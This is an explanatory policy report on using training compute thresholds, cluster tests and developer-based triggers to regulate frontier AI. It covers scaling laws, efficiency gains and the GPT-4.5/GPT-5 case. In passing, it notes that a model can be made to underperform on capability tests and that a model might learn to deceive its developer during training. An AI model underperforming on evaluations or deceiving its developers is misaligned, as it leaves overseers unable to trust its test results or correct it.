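# Regulating AI training compute and clusters by their link to model capabilities: thresholds and connection tests

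## From chips to deployed models: what a scope rule has to decide

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform to build and run AI models. Since 2023, several governments have used the amount of compute behind a model to decide which developers have extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. The European Union's AI Act works this way, and so do laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* compares. Other rules and proposals apply to large clusters of AI chips or to the chips themselves. A law's scope rule defines who and what the law covers.

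Suppose a company builds a language model in stages. It runs the first and longest stage on a cluster of 10,000 chips that it owns. It then rents 2,000 chips from a cloud provider for a month of reinforcement learning, training in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt steers its later behaviour. Finally, it serves the model to customers from a third cluster, owned by yet another firm. A law on powerful models could cover all of this hardware, only the cluster where most of the training took place, or the company instead of the hardware. Choosing between these options requires knowing what each piece of equipment contributes to the model.

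### The chain from chip to product

Logic chips perform operations, and memory chips hold the numbers used in those operations, as the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains. Most AI work runs on graphics processors, originally designed to render images, or on chips custom-built for AI.

A large model needs thousands of chips working on one job, so operators network them into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. In practice, operators mostly keep the chips together because communication over distance is inefficient. The same paper notes that a few companies, including Meta and Google, own compute on this scale, while most developers rent it. The hardware's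 owner and the model's developer are therefore often different firms.

In a training run, the cluster passes data through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Pre-training comes first and uses a broad body of text or other data. Post-training then shapes the model through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on narrower data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures predate reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps.

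The training run produces a model, which consists of parameters and the code to run them. Anyone who has the files can copy them at almost no cost, but nobody can copy a chip that way. Heim and Koessler use "system" for everything built around the model, such as the interface and calls to other software.

Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. One request takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular product handles so many that their total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds the legal complication that the developer who trained the model, the firm that serves it and the user who types the request are often three different parties.

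| Link | In the example | What a rule can measure there | Who has the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | An AI processor | Speed | Manufacturer |
| Cluster | 10,000 owned chips, 2,000 rented, and the serving cluster | Combined speed, network bandwidth | Operator or cloud provider |
| Training run | Pre-training, then reinforcement learning | Total operations | Developer; the cloud provider in part |
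| Model | The finished parameters | Cumulative training compute, test results | Developer; outside testers for some tests |
| Product | The service that customers use | Number of users, inference compute | The firm that serves the model |

### Total work and speed

Two quantities in that table have similar names. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, and the number of FLOP measures the total work in a job. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the compute behind a model to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

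Heim and Koessler use the A100 as an example, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion (3.12 × 10¹⁴) FLOP per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Real workloads run below full speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose the company in the example uses A100s and achieves 40% of their peak. Its own cluster then does the following work in 90 days of pre-training:

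10,000 chips × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2,000 rented chips, running at the same utilisation for 30 days, add about 0.65 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU threshold for the strictest class of model is 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training alone is 3% below the threshold, but the two stages together total 10.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3.5% above it. The strictest duties therefore apply only if the work on the rented chips counts towards the total.

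The AI Act counts that month's compute, since its recitals include fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before release. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, but its threshold is ten times higher and this model would stay well below it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would burden many small firms.

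A speed threshold classifies the same equipment differently. The company's own cluster has a peak of about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about 32 times as fast. A cluster far too slow for that rule can still produce a model that crosses the EU threshold, given about 93 days at the same utilisation. The serving cluster might be fast enough to require a report even if it never trains anything, because speed determines only how soon a cluster could finish a large training run.

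*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set numerical limits on total training compute, post-training compute or processing speed.

### How much, and linked to what

Under a compute threshold, a duty applies above a certain amount of computation or computing speed. A connection test instead covers a cluster of any size if it has the required link to a capable model. Lawyers call this link a nexus, and they have long disputed how strong it must be in water, tax and environmental law.

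The scope of a connection test depends heavily on its verb. A statute that covers "any cluster used to train" a capable model covers the company's own cluster. It also covers the rented chips if "train" includes reinforcement learning, in which case the cloud provider owes a duty because of its customer's actions. It doesn't cover the serving cluster, though that is the only hardware in the example that the public interacts with. The wording "used to train or operate" would add the serving cluster and every other machine that runs a copy of the model.

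A legislator can also combine the two approaches. According to Sastry and colleagues, Executive Order 14110 did this for cloud services by extending its reporting rule to cases where a foreign customer used enough compute to pass the model threshold, on a cluster that also exceeded the speed threshold.

Compute thresholds can cover too many models as well as too few. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model which generates language is general-purpose. But they say that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A fixed threshold can also cover more models as it ages. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models would soon pass the higher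 threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which dates from 2023.

ESM3, a model of proteins, shows the opposite error. Its developers used about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU figure, yet *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could and should place it in the strictest class on other grounds. Inference creates a wider gap between training compute and capability. A developer can get better answers from a modest model by letting it reason for longer or sampling many attempts, without adding to its training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. His figures are illustrative, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that inference can substitute for some training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues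 that one would have to stretch the AI Act's phrase about compute "used for training" quite far to capture what makes reasoning models capable.

A connection test can be too broad or too narrow. A broad test covers a hospital server that runs a downloaded copy of the model, or a workstation on which an engineer once tested it. A narrow one, such as "the cluster on which the developer pre-trained the model", misses rented chips used for reinforcement learning, even if that training gave the model its most worrying skills. It also gives the developer a reason to move work to clusters that the definition doesn't cover.

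### Why lawmakers chose compute

The basic reason to build a law on compute despite these errors is that models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Researchers have measured this relationship in some detail. The other reasons are practical.

Developers can calculate training compute. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so, as the European Commission points out, a single figure reflects both. It is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold without changing methods generally ends up with a weaker model. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress in the field, not evasion.

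Developers also know a model's training compute early. A firm that books thousands of chips for months has to budget for them, so the European Commission expects an estimate before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the firm must notify the Commission within two weeks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, contrasts this with test results, which exist only after development, and data on a model's effects, which exist only after release. A legislator who wants safeguards in place during training, such as protection against theft of the model, can't make them depend on a fact that nobody will know until training is over.

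A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without learning anything about the model's design or data, which Heim and Koessler count as a major advantage over capability tests. A regulator could arrange for developers' compute figures to be checked this way, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on the developers' own figures and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them.

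Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million in chip rental and 10²⁶ about $70 million, using a rental price that they call optimistic and leaving out staff and experiments. A threshold at that level exempts universities and most start-ups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is light because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. That argument will be weaker by 2030, because a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms each year as compute gets cheaper. Mondaq cites projections of over 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by then.

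### A first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds claim that compute measures danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of loose correlations in which more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each step loses information, and risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can cope with misuse. They conclude that such a crude measure should trigger only light or provisional duties. A model above the threshold would be subject to notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer must keep. They compare this with the approach of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does.

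The AI Act follows this pattern in part. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a developer may rebut this presumption, and that the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

That power to designate matters because later tests can release a harmless model that the filter catches, but they cannot correct the mistake when it misses a dangerous one. Calling compute "only a filter" is therefore a much better answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too much than to the complaint that they cover too little. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and prominent critic of compute thresholds, makes the second complaint. As Ansari summarises her, the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and does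 not account for how people use a model after training. Ansari largely agrees, but he would keep thresholds as a pre-screen and add rules on inference. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly advises against using training compute alone and says it is best used as a cheap initial screen.

### Who uses a scope rule, and in what order

The legislator has to choose words and numbers that will still make sense after the next change in training methods. The regulator has to apply them with a limited staff, and needs to know which notifications to expect so that it can follow up when one is missing. A developer's lawyer wants an answer before the company commits money to a training run, so Tam, in *United States*, advises companies to assess whether their existing operations fall within the new laws. The cloud provider knows exactly how many chips the customer in the opening example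 rented, but may not know that they were improving a model which another cluster had already brought to within 3% of a legal threshold.

For all of them the work has a sensible order:

1. Establish how well training compute predicts capability, since a weak link would undermine everything after it.
2. Choose what the rule attaches to: the model, the developer, a tested capability or the hardware.
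3. Fix a method of counting, including who answers for compute when one firm fine-tunes, distils or merges another's model.
4. Set the threshold and a way of updating it. The number comes after the counting method because, as the rented chips showed, the same model can fall on either side of it.
5. For hardware, decide whether a limit on speed is enough.
6. If it isn't, write a connection test, borrowing from fields that have already argued over such links: water, tax and environmental law, export control and nuclear safeguards.
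7. Decide who checks the facts and how a company can contest the result.

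## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

Every compute rule is based on the assumption that a model trained with more computation can do more. There is strong evidence that more computation reduces a language model's error in predicting text. The evidence that it improves any particular skill is weaker, and legislators mostly worry about particular skills.

### What scaling laws relate

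During pre-training, a language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token, on average. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 1 in 10, and 1.6 if it was 1 in 5.

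A scaling law is a curve, fitted to past training runs, that relates loss to compute, model size and the amount of data. In its simplest form, with C for training compute and L for the loss on text that the model has not seen, it is:

L = E + k / C^α

E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants k and α come from fitting the curve, and α is small. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what remains. Progress is smooth but takes large increases in compute, which is why people in this field compare models by factors of ten.

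The scaling-law formula assumes the same architecture, similar data and the same training method. Improving these changes the formula's constants. Hooker (2024) also notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a scaling law often rests on fewer than 100 data points, because each point is a trained model.

### From prediction error to a given task

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase, and few depend on knowing how to finish a proof or find a flaw in a program. A model can therefore improve a lot at a rare skill while its average loss hardly changes.

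Scoring also makes progress look more uneven. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, it completes the task about 1% of the time at 80% reliability per step, 12% at 90%, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. The model improves steadily at each step, but someone who looks only at finished tasks sees a sudden jump. Heim and Koessler make the same point about exact answers in mathematics. They add that a smoother measure might forecast such jumps, but that finding the right one is hard.

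In favourable cases, a second formula connects loss to a task score:

y = a × e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the score, x is the prediction error on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this kind of relationship holds by classifying the curves for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to read, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement.

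Small changes in method also changed how performance varied with scale. Lourie and colleagues compared two research teams' results on ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, performance rose and fell as scale increased in one team's data but followed a clean curve in the other's. Among other differences, the teams had given the models different numbers of answer choices.

The 39% figure is probably a poor guide to the largest models. One of the two datasets contained no model above 1 billion parameters, and models that small perform near chance on many tasks, which makes curves look flat or noisy. Lourie and colleagues attribute one missing trend to the narrow range of models. Still, the result is good evidence that nobody can assume a smooth curve for a task without testing it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

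In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best performance that developers can reach after post-training from a given amount of pre-training compute. This is closer to what a regulator needs to know than average performance. They used results on six benchmarks from about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested versions of models, released between 2022 and 2026. For each benchmark they fitted a curve that 98% of the models at a given compute level should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves are at 83% for a test of following instructions, 54% for hard mathematics problems and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

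Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves on models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. They also found that among raw pre-trained models, one with more compute often scored lower than one with less, while the upper limit after post-training rose consistently with compute. That helps the case for thresholds, because a regulator cares about what someone could get out of a model after post-training.

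This evidence is limited in three ways. After the first period, each period in the main test lasted only three months, while a statute has to last for years. Zhang and colleagues also tested only within the range of compute that their curves already covered, but a threshold at the frontier (the most capable models of the day) concerns models beyond that range. Finally, compute improved the predictions only moderately. A baseline that used the same flat line for every model, regardless of compute, missed its target share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve.

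### Algorithmic efficiency

As developers find better architectures, training methods and data, they need less compute to reach the same capability. Published estimates of the annual reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers 2012 to 2023 and concerns only pre-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at about 6. Because no single test covers both weak and strong models, the team, from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The team used the scale to compare how much compute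 a given capability took in different years. They describe their result as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of its researchers made the estimate by fitting a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given capability with the least training compute at each date.

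The table applies each rate to a capability that first required 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, low | Catch-up with post-training, 2023–2025 | 16× | 6.3 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² |
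| MIRI, high | Catch-up with post-training, 2023–2025 | 60× | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

Part of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. The figure of 3 leaves out post-training, which improved greatly after 2023. Catch-up progress is also narrower than progress in general, because it describes how little compute a later developer needs to match a capability that somebody has already reached. That developer knows the goal is achievable, can read the published methods and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The leader doesn't have these advantages to the same extent.

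*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that one well-known estimate of how much better methods have contributed to image recognition could change about tenfold, depending on whether the researcher picks an easy or a difficult level of performance. Growth in compute soon brings even old methods up to an easy level, so better methods seem to have contributed little, whereas at a difficult level they seem to have contributed nearly everything.

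The estimate of 60 is probably too high as a measure of training efficiency alone. Newer developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and newer models often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the work from training to inference. But the estimate of 3 looks too low. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, agreed in a discussion of the MIRI estimate that catch-up progress is faster than that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the overall rate at several times a year, possibly ten or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may explain most of the gain.

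A fixed legal threshold becomes less effective as training grows more efficient, whether or not the exact rate is settled. Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls by only a factor of 3 each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes a ninth of that after two years. A threshold still set at 10²⁵ FLOP would then miss a new model trained with that smaller amount.

### Post-training

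Post-training used to be a finishing stage that took little compute, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. This already weakened the link between compute and capability, but if every developer got a similar boost, ranking models by compute would still roughly rank them by capability.

Reasoning training disrupted the link between training compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), researchers developed methods around September 2024 that made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, at a hundredth of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance,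 though it says this figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could reach the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Total training cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, so the model would count as much smaller under a compute threshold.

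But developers can scale up post-training with little extra compute only while it is a small share of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute reaches 10% after four months and equals it after eight. From then on, each further tripling takes about as much compute as tripling a whole pre-training run, so total compute again reflects the effort that went into the model. A rule benefits from this only if it counts post-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pre-training alone, and a law that followed them would miss a growing share of the work.

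### Inference compute and distillation

The benefit of extra inference depends on the task. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and software can check each answer, as it often can in programming. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Making 20 attempts is nearly useless if the model succeeds only once in a million, and without a reliable checker nobody knows which of the 20 answers to keep. Gains from extra inference compute can also level off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Further research can raise this limit, and the same paper reproduces a case in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. It concludes that inference is a serious problem for training thresholds. A threshold that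 included inference would depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer made it, so the same model file could be legal for one customer and illegal for another.

Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer has a large model produce answers, often with worked reasoning, and trains a smaller model on them. The small model needs much less compute than it would to learn the same things from raw text, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this could keep a comparably capable model below a threshold. Much of the compute behind the small model went into the large one, and whether a law should add the two together is a question about how to count compute.

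Because distillation requires someone to train the large model first, training compute can still indicate which developer reaches a capability first. It is much less informative about the developers who follow.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest test so far of how well training compute predicts capability. Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. That would break an earlier pattern. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which defended thresholds when GPT-4 was a current model, argued that frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute".

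Epoch AI treats the exact figures for GPT-4.5 as uncertain, so any total for its training compute is an estimate. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a newsletter post by tmychow, gives GPT-4.5 ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. A common outside estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 at 2 × 10²⁶. An informal estimate in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. That implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. At Heim and Koessler's rental price of $70 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's illustrative $200 million for GPT-4.5 would buy about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

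There is less evidence about GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI says that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If GPT-5 did too, it used under 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI also attributes a tenfold saving in compute to reasoning training, and dividing the GPT-4.5 estimates by ten gives 2 to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Training compute, reconstructed | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? | Capability score (Ho and colleagues) |
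|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 to 6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Very probably | 2.09 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 2 to 6 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Probably not | 2.65 |

The last column uses the combined benchmark scale, on which GPT-5 leads GPT-4.5 by 0.56. Ho and colleagues find that the frontier advances by about 0.55 a year, so the gap is about a year of progress. They also fitted a formula that converts capability scores into the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person needs for them. By that formula, GPT-5 can complete tasks about eight times as long as GPT-4.5 can.

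If these reconstructions are right, a threshold of 10²⁶ covers the weaker model but misses the stronger one, GPT-5, while the EU's threshold covers both. The GPT-5 reconstruction is the less certain of the two, though, and the model's total could be above 10²⁶.

More pre-training was still improving models. The newsletter post fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and GPT-4.5 performed on that trend or slightly above it. Meta released the eight models within eight months of each other in 2024, so differences between them should mostly reflect scale rather than better methods. But buyers compare a model with its competitors, and the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

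Training compute predicted GPT-4.5's performance fairly well under the old recipe, but GPT-5 used a new one. GPT-5's score also partly reflects inference compute, since the high setting lets the model reason for longer, and the benchmark comparison can't separate this effect from that of training.

Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice to time pressure. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, specialised data and time than the company could spare while competitors were gaining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It made that forecast a year before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The new model's scores can't confirm the forecast because they don't show how much compute went into training.

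### Hooker's case and the reply

Hooker opposed compute thresholds a year before GPT-5, and the episode supports a good part of her case. She argues that the relation between compute and performance is too unstable for a fixed number, and that nobody can say which abilities will appear at which scale. She also says legislators never justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other figure.

Much of her evidence comes from a public leaderboard for downloadable models. Over about two years, the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 39% to 77%. She also lists large models that much smaller ones outscored, such as Falcon, whose 180-billion-parameter model was outscored by a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion.

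That comparison is less striking in FLOP than in parameters. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 but used only about 5 times the compute, because compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens. Their developers report that Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. The comparison shows that better data and methods can overcome a fivefold difference in compute. Both models fall well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so it doesn't show that compute fails to rank the largest models. GPT-5 is better evidence for Hooker's position than the examples she had in 2024.

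Another of her objections, which doesn't depend on rankings, is that the law treats models trained with the same compute alike, when one may be much safer because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Extra post-training for safety could even push the safer model over the compute threshold.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, as the EU's poverty line follows median income. Regulators would combine several measures into a risk index and examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, recommends similar changes. Cohere, which employed Hooker as head of its research lab, develops language models and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. This is a reason to check her argument, though most of her evidence is public.

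Heim and Koessler agree with some of Hooker's criticism. They cite her when they call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, and they accept that it could stop working as one if pre-training became less important. But they object that she judges thresholds as if they had to measure risk, when existing laws mostly use them as a first filter.

They also doubt that her alternatives would work better as a first step. A developer can make a model underperform on a capability test, and nobody can run the test before the model exists. An index built partly on test scores would have the same weaknesses. Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain from better methods, but they advise regulators against using it for now because researchers disagree on how to measure that gain.

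They expected post-training to bring gradual gains, and thought it unlikely to lift a model to the level of others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Reasoning training appeared within months of their paper, and a year later GPT-5 beat a model trained with perhaps ten times as much compute. That is one order of magnitude, so their prediction about the size of the gains is still literally correct, but their expectation that gains would be gradual has held up less well. Their defence of thresholds as a filter holds up better, as long as legislators set the threshold low enough to include a model like GPT-5.

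### A sign of the frontier at a given date

People often use "compute predicts capability" to mean two different things. One is that, at any given time, the models with the most training compute include most of the most capable ones. The other is that a certain amount of compute corresponds to the same level of capability in any year.

The evidence supports the first claim, within a margin of error. Competing firms have access to broadly similar methods at any one time, and more compute usually helps when methods are similar, as the Llama 3 trend and the upper limits in Zhang and colleagues' data both suggest. But GPT-5 led with less training compute than its predecessor, and Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most leading models without clearly beating them. Judging by GPT-5, a threshold meant to catch frontier models should be at least about ten times lower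 than the compute used in the largest training run at the time. That estimate is based on one well-studied case, and another change in training methods could widen the margin.

The second claim fails within a few years on any of the efficiency estimates. A capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would have needed about 2.8 × 10²³ by 2025 at Ho and colleagues' rate, and less than 10²³ at either of MIRI's rates. The European Commission starts to regard a language model as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP. This fall in required compute is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation, in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, that frontier capabilities will be widely available in less than a year through open models that run on a personal computer.

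A fixed compute threshold therefore misses newer models that match earlier frontier models with less compute, and it covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

Whether training compute predicts capability well enough for a law depends on the law's aim. Legislators who want each new level of capability examined when it first appears can use compute to identify the likely developers early enough to be useful. If they want to control every model that can help a novice make a pathogen, they can use compute to identify only the first such model, at best. A developer two years later might need a hundredth of the FLOP or less, so a law with that aim has to be based on something other than training compute.

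## Choosing what the rule attaches to: model, developer, capability or hardware

A trigger is the fact that brings someone under a law. Training compute is the usual trigger for advanced AI, but a legislator could instead use a developer's spending, a model's score on a test or the size of a cluster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises starting from the purpose of the law. A law meant to protect start-ups could exempt firms below a certain revenue, and a law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill could use tests of that skill as its trigger.

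The same report then discusses how early anyone can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can verify it. It cites experience in New York as a warning that an AI rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

### The model

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter largely by ruling out the alternatives. Estimating a model's risk directly requires experts to work through a great many possible accidents and attacks. Capability tests and user numbers come too late, but a developer can estimate training compute at the planning stage.

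However, they would keep compute out of most AI law. Hiring discrimination depends on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems arise in models of every size, so rules on either should not depend on a FLOP count. Where compute does trigger a rule, they would set a higher threshold for stricter duties.

### The developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the large companies that build the most advanced models instead of single models. The rules would apply to these companies whatever the properties of each model.

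They argue partly that compute is a weak measure. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month. The smaller one, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

The rest of their case would hold even if regulators could measure models perfectly, because some dangers come from how a company behaves. A foreign government might steal a poorly guarded training method and use it to build a powerful model. A badly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a skilled agent lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model has it.

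A law on models also has to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and add software to the models they have. Under a strict definition, developers would have to file paperwork for every small change, while a loose one could leave out an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to increase capability greatly, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

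Some writers compare AI developers with banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. US law therefore regulates many financial firms by characteristics such as size, but regulates drugs one product at a time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and a law could count only spending on compute. Because the test includes planned spending, it can apply before a training run starts. They also expect this threshold to need revision less often than a FLOP threshold, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

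They reject rules triggered by how people use AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in decisions such as hiring. As they read it, a company that posted a job on social media might have had to prepare both, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Rules on use also come too late for dangers that arise during training, such as a model learning to deceive its developer.

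A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few firms. If dangerous models from smaller developers became common, they would still want large developers regulated, but they admit they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

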